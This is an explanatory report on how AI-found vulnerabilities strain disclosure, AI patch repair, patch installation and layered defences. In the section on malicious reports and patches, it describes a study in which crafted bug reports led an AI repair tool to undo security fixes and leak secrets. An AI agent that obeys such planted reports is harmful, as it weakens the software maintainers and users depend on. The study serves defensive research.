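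The planned cuts to 30 days address a different problem, the growing chance that someone else will find the same flaw. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, gives this as Anthropic's reason. Ninety days of secrecy now looks too long for a serious flaw when the software's maker has enough staff. But Shepherd (2026), in *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, reports that the shorter limits will apply to open-source maintainers as well as companies. curl's maintainers would have met a 30-day limit for their serious flaw with one day to spare, after bringing a release forward. curl's ordinary eight-week release cycle is longer than the 45 days that Anthropic will allow for lesser flaws.

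Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension for a maintainer who is making progress, which would just cover an eight-week cycle. If Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about a flaw's severity, which affects the deadline, the maintainer's view normally prevails. Maintainers who do not reply within 15 days lose some of this flexibility, because Anthropic will then involve an outside coordinator and publish at the deadline. Project Zero, by contrast, is moving away from case-by-case decisions. Silvanovich writes that negotiating over grace periods, or over whether a bug is really fixed, is becoming unmanageable with so many reports.

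Anthropic also promises to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings, and says that a person has generally reviewed each report. The promise about pace could do more for an overloaded team than an extension, because it reduces the number of reports entering the queue. The statement about review does not match the record so far, since 63% of the reports counted in November had gone directly to maintainers. Anthropic's $35 million fund for securing open-source software, announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), may also help, although a new reviewer needs time to learn a project's code.

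curl has given up secrecy for most of its flaws. Since 26 October 2026 it has asked people to report those of low or medium severity in its public bug tracker, where anyone can help to assess and fix them, and it keeps only the serious ones private. A disclosure deadline has no meaning for a flaw that is public from the first day. Attackers can read the reports too, and they have until the next release to use them. The maintainers saw no way of avoiding this, and limited the policy to flaws below high severity because those do less harm.

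## Can AI write fixes that hold?

Overloaded maintainers could handle reports faster if each came with a patch they could trust. In most cases, AI agents can now write a patch that stops the reported attack. It is harder to tell whether the patch removes the flaw without breaking the rest of the software. Curl's maintainers had to do more work on most of the patches that came with their 45 reports.

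### How a repair system works

An automated repair system starts with a report and, ideally, an exploit. Suppose employees can log in to the freight company's server through a web page or a phone app. The system first reproduces the flaw by running the exploit, which logs in without a password. It then traces the request through the code to find the cause. The web page and the app call the same function, which opens a session unless the password check has reported a wrong password. When a request contains no password, the check never runs, so the function opens the session.

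Next, the system changes the code, rebuilds the program and runs the exploit again. It also runs the project's test suite, a collection of small programs that check whether features still work. If the exploit still works or a test fails, the system uses the error messages to try again. A thorough system then searches for variants of the attack that still succeed. If it finds none, it sends the patch to a programmer for review.

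Here are three possible patches for this flaw. The app also lets employees log in with a fingerprint instead of a password.

| Change to the code | Attack through the web page | Same attack through the app | Fingerprint login |
|---|---|---|---|
| The web page refuses requests without a password | Blocked | Gets in | Works |
| The shared function refuses requests without a password | Blocked | Blocked | Broken |
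| The shared function opens a session only after a check has succeeded | Blocked | Blocked | Works |

If the known exploit uses the web page and the test suite covers only password logins, all three patches pass, even though only the last one is correct.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) describes a real patch by an AI agent that left a flaw in place. The flaw was in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. One part of mruby translates a program and another runs it, and the two parts used different methods to pass long lists of values. The crash occurred in the part that runs programs, so the agent added a check there, but the mistake was in the part that translates them. After the patch, a similar operation could still read memory it should not, and some programs that had never crashed still produced wrong results without warning.

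A crash report lists the functions that were running when the program failed. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using GPT-5.6 Sol, changed one of those functions in 81% of its patches, often even where the original programmers had fixed the flaw somewhere else.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to build systems that find and patch flaws without human help. Seven of the original 42 teams reached the final. *SoK*, a detailed analysis of the contest (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), reports that each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for AI models, and that the systems ran on their own for about 143 hours.

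The organisers had planted 63 flaws in open-source software written in C and Java. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on past ones, so that the AI models could not have memorised the fixes. A patch earned more points than a proof that a flaw existed, and teams lost points if many of their submissions were wrong.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems searched 54 million lines of code, found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). These results combine all seven finalists and count a flaw if any system found it, so the percentages are an upper limit on what any one system achieved. Some summaries, such as one by the ACTION AI Institute, whose research supported a finalist, say that the teams found 77%. That figure and the matching 61% for patches are based on 70 planted flaws, a number that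 DARPA later corrected to 63.

The average cost was about $152 per contest task, whether or not the task produced a correct patch. The teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average.

The scores are a limited measure of the AI's quality. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the winner, Team Atlanta, and the others to reliability. One large project needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed the systems in second and third place. The researchers estimate that a system that applied standard techniques and kept running would have finished in the top three.

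### Repair tools after the contest

In *SoK*, a review of what AI can do at each stage of finding and fixing flaws, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) conclude that by October 2025 agents had found, confirmed and patched flaws in real software without human intervention. General-purpose coding agents have also become very good at stopping a known exploit. In tests by Shen and colleagues, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the exploit for 97.3% of 300 publicly known flaws, on a budget of at most $5 per flaw.

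That isn't directly comparable with the contest's 68%, because Codex was given each flaw together with an exploit, whereas the contest systems had to find the flaws first. Codex may also have seen some of the original programmers' published patches, since about a quarter of the patches from the agents the researchers tested on these flaws were extremely similar to them.

AI companies now offer repair tools as products. Google has CodeMender, OpenAI has its Daybreak tools, and Anthropic has Claude Security, which searches a customer's code and proposes fixes. Claude Security's customers patched 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks, which shows that companies are willing to use such fixes. The number doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many of the patches were correct.

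Companies can fix their own code without waiting for volunteers or a disclosure process. Their programmers know what the software should do and can approve a change the same day. If the company also runs the software, it can install the patch on its own servers and undo it if something breaks. An open-source maintainer has to consider users who run the code in ways the maintainer has never seen, and often has to fix several older versions.

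Lbath and colleagues examined public records of about 1,400 coordinated disclosures and found no clear change so far in the time from report to fix. Companies could still be fixing their own internal code faster, because those fixes rarely appear in such records. The result also suggests that writing the patch was seldom the slowest step in open-source projects.

### How many AI patches are correct?

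Several studies have checked AI patches more strictly than a typical repair system does. Zhang and colleagues gave the contest's planted flaws to Claude Code and to a simpler repair agent. Experts read the patches that had passed every automatic check and found that some were wrong. Some of these limited how many times a loop could run instead of correcting the mistake that made it endless. One stopped a crash in an image library but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Another introduced a memory leak.

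Shen and colleagues built a deliberately hard test of 213 tasks in which the cause of the crash lies outside the functions named in the crash report. They moved each flaw into a newer version of the software and changed the surrounding code so that a memorised patch would not fit. They tried several exploits against each patched program, then ran it on harmless inputs and compared the results with those of a correctly patched version.

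*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) evaluates AI-written patches for 112 past flaws from 84 projects. When programmers fix a flaw, they often add tests that specify how the software should behave from then on. The researchers hid these tests from the AI and used them to judge its patches.

| Study | Agent or model | Stopped the supplied exploit | Also passed the stricter check |
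|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Code (2025) | 53 patches | 33 of the 53 |
| Shen and colleagues | Best three of 11 agents | Over 97% of tasks | About half of tasks |
| Le and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% of flaws | 43.8% of flaws |
| Le and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% of flaws | 60.7% of flaws |

In each row, between a third and a half of the patches that stopped the supplied exploit failed the stricter check. When Shen and colleagues tried more exploits, the share of tasks solved fell to between 75% and 82%. It then fell to about half when they checked whether the software still behaved correctly. There were 67 tasks that none of the 11 agents solved, and spending more on each attempt did not help.

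A patch that fails the stricter check may still be secure. Le and colleagues give an example from the programming language PHP, where a function crashed when a program gave it a number and a list. A cautious patch stops the crash by rejecting mixed inputs, including a number with text, which the function is supposed to accept. That patch stops an attacker as well as the official one does, but it is still a bad patch for the maintainer because users would complain and some might not install it.

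Some AI-written patches keep the software working but leave the flaw open. These are more dangerous than patches that break the software, because ordinary tests do not reveal the problem. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) found that 10.3% of the patches it studied were of this kind and only 24.8% were fully correct.

Human programmers also write incomplete patches. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists fixes in three popular Python projects, PyYAML, Pillow and Django, that each left enough of a flaw to need a new CVE number. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. Comparing that rate with the much worse AI figures is unfair to AI, because the human fixes had presumably been reviewed, nobody had reviewed or corrected the AI patches, and PatchBench selected difficult cases.

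Better checking helps AI systems submit fewer wrong patches. In the contest, 16% of the winner's patches and 21% of the runner-up's were wrong, below the 38% for Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues found that the more accurate systems tried several exploits against each patch, fuzzed the patched program for a few minutes, or had a model criticise the patch before submission. Shellphish, which fuzzed its patches for five minutes, had no wrong ones, though it submitted fewer than the leaders and may have filtered out the hard cases.

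### Malicious reports and patches

An attacker could exploit overworked maintainers by offering them a patch that quietly adds a flaw. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) warns that such attacks cost a thousandth as much as defending against them, and that automated defences detect only about 62% of them. Both figures come from *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (Przymus, Happe and Cito, 2025), which tested whether misleading bug reports could get an AI repair tool to write the harmful patch itself. The study did not test malicious patches from outsiders.

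The researchers used a small AI model to write 51 such reports for copies of five well-known Python projects. In some reports, the model claimed that an earlier security fix had broken something and asked for its removal. In others, it asked for changes that would leak secrets or only waste the tool's time. The repair tool, which used Claude Sonnet 4, produced a patch for every report, and 46 of the 51 patches did what the attacker wanted. The tool undid the security fix in 13 of the 14 cases where a report asked for that.

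Each report cost the attacker about $0.0003 to write, while running the repair tool on it cost about $0.87, roughly 3,000 times as much. Detecting the attack cost much less than running the tool. Screening a report with the best single filter cost about $0.003, which is nine times the attacker's cost but still small.

The weakness of the filters is a bigger problem. The best one caught 24 of the 51 reports and also flagged 3 of 100 ordinary reports from a real project. The 62% comes from combining all the filters, which together caught 32. Few projects would want that combination, because one of its filters flagged 34 of the 100 ordinary reports. After the repair, an AI reviewer commented on possible security problems in 30 of the patches, but a person still had to read the comments and decide. The projects' own test suites helped little, because 35 of the patches caused no new failures.

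These tools date from 2025, and newer models may be harder to mislead. The figures are also weak evidence of how often a maintainer would accept a malicious patch from a stranger. Przymus and colleagues expect such patches to get more scrutiny than bug reports and to cost more to produce in large numbers. An experienced developer and a security specialist who read the reports found them plausible at first, but thought closer human review would stop most of the attacks. A maintainer with hundreds of reports waiting may not review each one that closely.

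### What human review still does

The reviewer of an AI patch has to judge whether it corrects the cause or only the place where the program crashed, whether an attacker could reach the same mistake another way, and whether the software still does what its users rely on. The test suite usually can't show these things. If the patch came from a stranger, the reviewer also has to ask whether the project wants the change at all.

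An agent can handle the earlier steps alone with little risk. It can reproduce the flaw, run the tests, search for variants, and reject any patch that fails to build or doesn't stop the exploit. This spares reviewers the most obvious failures, but they still have to judge the patches that look right.

Dropping the final approval is harder to justify. If a project accepted 100 patches as good as those of the contest's winner and runner-up, 16 to 21 of them would be wrong. A company might accept that risk for a minor internal tool with thorough tests, where it can quickly undo a change that breaks something. Being able to undo changes helps less when a patch is incomplete, because nothing appears to be broken. A person should therefore still approve changes to login code, permissions or encryption, and any patch that removes an existing security check. A project can automatically block such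 changes until someone approves them.

Le and colleagues argue that a patch that hides a flaw and damages a feature is worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance. That is true if the maintainers close the report. During an attack, though, they could release the unreviewed patch as a stopgap and keep the report open. The patch would block attackers who have only the known exploit while a programmer works on the underlying flaw.

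## How fast can patches be installed without breaking things?

Installing a patch can stop a business from working, which is one reason the freight company took 28 days to patch its remote-access server. Many organisations are about as slow, mostly for sensible reasons.

### Why installation takes weeks

Suppose the freight company spent three days finding out that it had the affected software and who was responsible for it, six days testing the patch, and 19 days waiting for its monthly maintenance window.

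The first delay comes from poor records. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, writes that some organisations still track security flaws in local spreadsheets and overlook whole systems. He recommends an inventory that updates itself and lists an owner for every system. Even a good list of products can miss a flaw in a product's components.

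Testing takes time because other software may depend on the behaviour that the patch changes. Staff install the patch on a copy of the system and check that people can still log in, print labels and send invoices. The patched server may also need a newer operating system, or stop working with an old version of the phone app, so staff may have to update and test those too.

The longest delay in installing a patch is often the wait for permission to restart. A running program keeps using the old code already loaded in memory, so most patches to servers and operating systems take effect only after a restart. Restarting disconnects everyone using the system, and an old machine may not start again properly. Companies therefore restart important systems during maintenance windows, which are periods agreed in advance when a short interruption does little harm.

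The yearly *Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, a telecommunications company, measures how quickly organisations fix flaws. The 2025 edition found that organisations fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws under attack in devices at the edge of a network, such as remote-access servers, during the year, and took a median of 32 days. The 2024 edition, which covered flaws on CISA's list more broadly, found that organisations needed about 55 days to fix half of them. Attackers were known to be using the flaws in both editions, so organisations had good reason to hurry. Both editions predate the surge in flaws found by AI.

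### The load in 2026

Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 170 flaws in October 2025 and about 1,400 in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). The 622 flaws fixed in July were a record at the time (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*). The security firm Qualys counted over 1,200 in the November update, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier (The Straits Times, 2026, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*). Across all software, the number of CVE entries for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November.

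Microsoft combines the fixes for each product into one update, so an administrator doesn't install 1,200 separate patches, and the work grows more slowly than the number of fixes. But each update now changes more code, and removing one faulty fix usually means removing the whole update. Suppose each fix has a one in a thousand chance (an invented figure) of breaking something at a company that uses all the products. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is about 16% with 170 fixes and about 75% with 1,400.

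Some companies have hired more people to keep up with patching. Forlini (2026) reports in *A failure of implementation* that Bank of America took on 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model.

### The outages of 12 to 17 November 2026

Over six days in mid-November, a series of failures hit large American companies and government agencies. None of the organisations blamed an attack, and many people suspected that rushed patches were the common cause. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) collected the explanations given at the time, and the table combines them with later statements.

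| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email and other Microsoft 365 services | A hidden Windows defect that appeared under heavy load |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The air traffic network | Replacement of old copper wiring, which flooded the network with data |
| 13 November | Workday | Payroll and timekeeping | Services at a backup site wrote to the live databases |
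| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments and online banking | A software bug in its own hardware systems |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Pilots' applications | A "technology issue", with no details |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified internal network | Maintenance, which the director of national intelligence tied to patches |
| 17 November | Apple | Apple Pay, iCloud and the App Store | An internal update |

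Some Microsoft customers lost email for just under a day, according to *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026). Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, traces the failure to servers that direct traffic to its email service. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of these servers, traffic from Teams, another Microsoft product, had moved onto them, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft writes that the servers would normally have handled this load, but a defect made them stop responding.

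Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the defect came from a July update. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* adds that newer servers proved more vulnerable than those in the test labs. Microsoft's explanation shows that a fault can survive both testing and months of ordinary use, and it doesn't involve a patch rushed out in November.

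The FAA stopped flights nationwide for about five hours. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) reports that workers at an Arkansas site were replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable when the new connection overwhelmed an older system. According to Hochstein, the FAA's working theory is that a new router set off about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights from Friday to Sunday, according to Newsday's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026). The work was an equipment upgrade, and nobody has tied it to a security flaw.

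The link between patching and the NSA's network disruptions is well established. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) describes three days of trouble. The NSA staggered its employees' arrival because logging in put the most strain on the network. The agency mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did not come back up as expected when staff patched them after flaws came to light in the programming language PHP.

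The evidence that the NSA rushed is weaker, because news of critical PHP flaws was out by 23 October, 25 days before the outage, and the agency said the work was scheduled. Matishak's *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (2026) also reported on 18 November that nobody had established whether AI or a person had found the flaw in question, although CNBC had called October AI's "Black October" in a headline about the PHP flaws.

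Wall Street executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that the week's outages at the banks and the NSA happened because rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had temporarily overwhelmed their systems, according to three unnamed people who spoke to The Washington Sun. Stanciuc, who relays this account, had not confirmed it independently. Forlini reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked the outages to botched patches.

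The claim gained a named source on 24 November, when Bank of America's CEO, Brian Moynihan, blamed recent banking glitches on real-time patching prompted by AI (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Moynihan is in a position to know about his own bank, but he and the other executives also have an interest in this explanation, since urgent security work sounds better than a careless mistake. Chase's "software bug" fits either account, because a patch can contain a bug or expose an old one.

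Patching therefore caused the NSA outage and probably some of the trouble at banks. Published explanations for the Microsoft, FAA and Workday failures give other causes, and United and Apple have said too little to tell whether patching was responsible. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the government had "zero evidence" of a connection between the events, but he also said that patching was causing short-term disruption. Both can be true, since several organisations can be under the same pressure to patch without one failure causing another.

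Most of the known causes do resemble patching, in that someone had changed a working system. The FAA installed a router, Microsoft took servers out for maintenance, and Apple updated its software. A company that patches more often will make more such changes.

### How long should a company wait?

Patching immediately risks installing a faulty patch, while waiting gives attackers more time. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (2002), Beattie, Arnold and colleagues looked for the day that would minimize the combined harm from both risks. From data on earlier patches, they estimated that the best times to install were 10 and 30 days after release.

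A simplified version has two costs, one from waiting and one from a faulty patch. Let *h* be the chance per day that an attacker breaks in through the flaw, and *L* the loss from a break-in. Waiting *t* days then costs about *h·L·t*. Let *f* be the chance that a patch installed on its first day breaks something, and *C* the cost of that failure. The chance of failure falls at a rate *k* as the company tests the patch and the maker fixes faults that other customers run into.

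expected cost = *h·L·t* + *f·C*·e^(−*kt*)

The best moment comes when one more day adds as much attack risk as it removes failure risk:

best wait = (1/*k*) · ln(*k·f·C* / (*h·L*))

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the freight company would lose $1 million in a break-in and has a 0.1% chance of one each day, so *h·L* is $1,000 a day. A patch installed on the first day has a 5% chance of causing a failure that also costs $1 million, so *f·C* is $50,000. With *k* = 0.2, the failure risk falls by about 18% a day. The best wait is then ln(10) / 0.2, or 11.5 days. If the attack risk rises fivefold, the best wait falls to 3.5 days. If it rises tenfold, the company should install the patch at once.

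| Cost of attack risk per day | Install at once | After 3.5 days | After 11.5 days | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $50,000 | $28,300 | **$16,500** | $28,200 |
| $5,000 | $50,000 | **$42,300** | $62,500 | $140,200 |
| $10,000 | **$50,000** | $59,800 | $120,000 | $280,200 |

At the lowest attack risk, waiting 28 days to install a patch is too long but no worse than waiting 3.5 days. At the highest risk, waiting 28 days costs more than five times as much as installing immediately. A monthly schedule that was tolerable when exploits appeared slowly can become very expensive when AI speeds up attackers.

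The model leaves out changes in attack risk, which may be low for two days and then jump when an exploit becomes available, as it did for BeyondTrust's customers. The benefit of waiting also depends on other customers installing the patch first. If every customer waited 11 days, nobody would report the faults during that time. Some failures depend on a company's own old equipment, so no other customer will discover them, and waiting without testing does little to prevent them.

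Under the formula, making failed patches less costly would improve the trade-off. If the freight company could halve the cost of a failed patch, for instance by undoing it quickly, *f·C* would be $25,000. At the fivefold attack risk, the best wait would then fall from 3.5 days to zero, and the expected cost from $42,300 to $25,000.

### Choosing what to patch first

Ranking patches lets a company quickly fix the few flaws that attackers use and test the other patches properly. But it is hard to know early enough which flaws those are. A list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) is the most reliable guide, but CISA listed the BeyondTrust flaw after the first attacks on BeyondTrust's customers.

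The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is meant to give earlier warning. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, uses it to publish a daily estimate of the chance that someone will exploit each CVE within the next 30 days. The estimate comes from a statistical model of past attacks, so it could be too low if AI lets attackers exploit flaws they used to ignore. It also covers attacks anywhere in the world and doesn't consider whether a particular company's server is reachable.

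Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon University developed with CISA, takes local facts into account. It uses a short series of questions instead of a score. The questions cover whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they can reach the system from the internet, whether they can automate the attack, and how much harm it would do. In the version for organisations that run software, the answers lead to one of four decisions: defer the patch, install it on schedule, install it ahead of schedule, or act immediately. The flaw in the freight company's remote-access server would call for immediate action. The same kind of flaw in a label printer that only two warehouse computers can reach could wait for the scheduled patch.

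Any ranking will delay patches for some dangerous flaws. Suppose a company's software has 2,000 of the year's new flaws, and attackers use 28 of them. If the company rushes patches for the 100 that look worst, and those include 24 of the 28, it cuts its urgent work by 95% but leaves four exploited flaws for later. deSouza adds that AI agents can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. For example, an attacker can use one flaw to get onto a machine, then exploit another that looked harmless because it only works for someone already there. Ranking can therefore help a company decide which patches to install first, but it doesn't justify never installing the rest.

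### Making fast patches safer

With **staged rollout**, a company installs a patch on a few machines and watches them before continuing with larger groups. A fault in the patch then stops 20 laptops instead of 2,000. On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once instead of in stages. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, and many needed manual repair.

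That case also shows the limits of rollback, or returning to the previous version, because a machine that can't start can't receive the correction. Rollback can also fail if the new version has changed the format of a database. Staging is little help to a company with only one remote-access server. A second server would let the freight company patch one while employees use the other. For the most critical work, deSouza recommends a fallback that runs on different technology, so that one bad patch can't stop both.

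**Automatic updates** remove the wait for someone to notice and approve a patch. Browsers and phones already work this way, and deSouza advises building internet-facing systems to do the same where possible. The customer then relies on the maker to test and stage the updates, which is reasonable for an office laptop but harder to accept for a system that controls a warehouse's conveyor belts.

**Patching without a restart** changes a program's code while it is running. Several versions of Linux can patch the core of the system this way. Microsoft's equivalent, hotpatching, cuts a Windows server's planned restarts from twelve a year to four. The method can't deliver every fix, and a machine that rarely restarts may have a fault that only appears at the next restart.

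**Temporary blocks** protect a system while staff test the patch. The freight company could put a filter in front of its server that rejects login requests without a password, or allow connections only from company laptops. In the previous section's example, blocking only the web page would have let attackers in through the app. A filter also fails if an attacker can word the request differently. But a block can be in place within hours, and removing it is usually easier than removing a patch. deSouza recommends getting approval for such measures in advance, so that staff don't have to find a manager in the middle of the night.

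In the formula, blocks lower *h*, and rollout in stages lowers *C*. Better automatic testing raises *k*, because the company finds faults sooner. Yuval Itzchakov, technology chief of A Security, which sells automated attack testing, told The Straits Times that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without the full round of tests. A block is most useful in these cases, because it can give the company the extra days it needs to finish testing.

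### When the update is the attack

Installing an update quickly is dangerous if the update is malicious. Modern programs include hundreds of packages, ready-made components that programmers download from public collections. An attacker who steals a package maintainer's account can publish a new version with harmful code, and automatic tools may install it within minutes.

In September 2025, attackers tricked the maintainer of several popular JavaScript packages into giving up his login. They published malicious versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. Other programmers noticed, and the versions were removed within hours. A company that updated its packages automatically that afternoon could have installed them, but waiting until the next day would have avoided them.

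Some programmers therefore set a waiting period, or cooldown, during which their tools ignore new versions. William Woodruff (2025), in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, looked at ten attacks of this kind and found that in eight, the malicious version was available for less than a week. He argues that attacks would still be discovered if everyone waited, because security firms find most of these versions by scanning new releases.

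Waiting a week before installing an update does not always leave enough time for someone to find a backdoor in it. XZ Utils is a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. In February 2024, someone who had spent years gaining its maintainer's trust released a version with a backdoor. An engineer discovered it about five weeks later, after noticing that logins were slightly slow. Most Linux users escaped because the stable versions of their systems had not yet adopted the release.

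Cooldowns conflict with fast patching, and deSouza acknowledges the tension between updating at once and keeping versions a company already trusts. If a package has a serious flaw, waiting seven days for the fix could be riskier than installing a release that might be malicious. A company can make an exception for a version that fixes a publicly listed flaw, but it should check that the listing comes from someone other than the package's own account, because an attacker would also call a malicious version a security fix. A programmer or an AI tool can read the changes in an urgent fix before anyone installs it.

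### Deadlines for urgent and routine patches

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to install updates by default and justify any they leave out. Its 2024 guidance on managing vulnerabilities sets targets of five days for internet-facing systems, seven for operating systems and applications, and 14 for internal systems or those cut off from other networks. Hendrix and Faler note that in May 2026 the NCSC warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave".

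CISA's deadlines bind only civilian agencies of the US federal government. The directive that created its KEV list in 2021 normally gave them two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw, or six months if the flaw's CVE number was assigned before 2021. CISA can set shorter deadlines, and in July 2025 it gave agencies one day to fix a flaw in Citrix remote-access equipment.

A patching deadline's starting point matters as much as its length. The NCSC counts from the release of the update, while CISA counts from the day it lists the flaw. For the BeyondTrust flaw, the NCSC's five days would have ended two days before CISA listed it.

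The company could turn all this into three sets of rules:

| Type of update | First step | Install |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw under attack, or one that gives control of an internet-facing system without a login | Block or restrict access the same day | Within one or two days, after a short test of essential functions |
| Other security patches | Test on a small group of machines | Within one to two weeks |
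| New package versions with no security fix | Wait seven days | With the next planned release |

The first row only works if it stays short. Severity scores alone would fill it quickly, especially if they come from a model that overrates its findings, as Anthropic's did. Some systems will also miss their deadline because the patch breaks something essential to the business. For those, deSouza recommends a written exception that names the risk, has a manager's approval and is reviewed regularly. Without the review, a temporary exception can easily leave a server unpatched for years.

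## Do layered defences still stop an AI attacker?

The owner of a server with an unpatched flaw has to rely on other protections. The freight company had few, and its intruder reached the backups without facing any that would have stopped a person, let alone an AI agent.

### Six layers

The simplest protection is to reduce what attackers can reach. The freight company needs its remote-access server, but it could take the server's administration page off the internet and shut down old websites that nobody uses. Attackers can't exploit a flaw in a service they can't reach, whether it is a zero-day or an n-day. In December 2026 the UK's NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer services and patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

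Phishing-resistant login protects against fake login pages, which can defeat phone codes by passing them to the real site within seconds. With a passkey or a hardware security key, the employee's device holds a secret that never leaves it. The real site sends a random challenge, and the device signs it together with the address of the site the browser is visiting, so the real site rejects a signature made for a fake address. The NSA and CISA urge software makers to require multi-factor authentication for privileged users, ideally the phishing-resistant kind. Phishing-resistant login would not have kept out the freight company's intruder, who skipped the login, but he could not have used the administrator's password he found later without the key.

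Least privilege means giving programs, as well as accounts, only the rights they need. An intruder who takes over a program gets its rights, so taking over a remote-access server is less useful if that server can't read customer records.

Segmentation might let the remote-access server reach the staff directory and three applications, but not the backup server. Many companies are less strict. In a survey published by Zero Networks, which sells segmentation tools, 12% of organisations had direct administrative paths from users' machines to servers, according to SecurityBrief UK.

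Limits on outgoing traffic work the same way at the edge of the network. A file server rarely needs to contact unknown internet addresses. Blocking those connections makes it harder for an intruder to send out stolen files or control tools from outside, though the intruder may be able to hide this traffic in connections to a permitted service.

Offline backups are copies on disconnected disks, which an intruder can't encrypt. The freight company would need a copy from before 20 April, when the intruder got in, because later copies might include his changes.

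### Barriers and effort

Some protections are barriers, which an attacker can't pass without a secret they lack or an unfixed flaw. Others only slow the attacker down. Most of the six layers can be either, depending on how a company sets them up.

| Layer | A version that only costs effort | A version that is a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed services | Moving the administration page to an unusual address | Removing it from the internet |
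| Login | A password that takes many guesses | A passkey or hardware key |
| Least privilege | An administrator's password buried among thousands of files | No such password on the machine |
| Segmentation | A large, confusing network with no internal blocks | A firewall that allows only listed connections |
| Outgoing traffic | A list of known malicious sites to block | A list of the only permitted destinations |
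| Backups | A backup server with an obscure name | A disconnected copy |

The effort in the middle column used to help deter attackers. If searching 40,000 files for a password takes a person two weeks, many attackers will choose another victim, but an AI agent might do it in an afternoon for a few dollars. By contrast, guessing a random 128-bit key at a trillion guesses a second would take around five billion billion years on average, so cheap labour doesn't make it practical.

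In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026), Anthropic expected that defences that work mainly by making an attack tedious would become less effective against attackers using models like Mythos Preview, while hard barriers would remain valuable.

An exercise with human attackers shows both kinds. CISA (2024) describes how its red team, a group that attacks an organisation with permission, took over one part of a US federal agency's network. The team could not move from there into the Windows part because it had no credentials. It got into that part separately by phishing, then found unsecured administrator credentials. These gave it control of the whole Windows network, and it then used the agency's trusted connections to enter a partner organisation.

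The ExploitGym tests provide a partial check with AI. Switching the standard protections back on defeated most but not all of Mythos Preview's exploits. One of those protections places code and data at random locations in memory, but a second flaw can reveal those locations. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability both to turn flaws into partial exploits and to combine these into complete attacks.

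Anthropic's distinction is therefore useful but slightly too simple. A firewall is a barrier only while nobody knows a way through it, and AI has made such ways easier to find. A well-protected key or a disconnected disk doesn't depend on the absence of flaws in the same way, so it should hold up better.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a company has three layers and an attacker gets past each one 20% of the time. If the layers are independent, the chance that one attempt gets past all three is

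0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

That looks safe against a person. At two working days per attempt, 500 attempts would take him about four years. An AI agent can make many attempts at once, and the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

1 − 0.992^500 ≈ 98%

All 500 attempts would cost $17,500 at $35 each, roughly what GPT-5.5 cost per flaw in ExploitGym. Adding a fourth layer of the same quality would reduce the attacker's chance of success only to 55%. To lower that chance to 5% with three layers, the company would have to improve each layer until attackers got past it less than 5% of the time.

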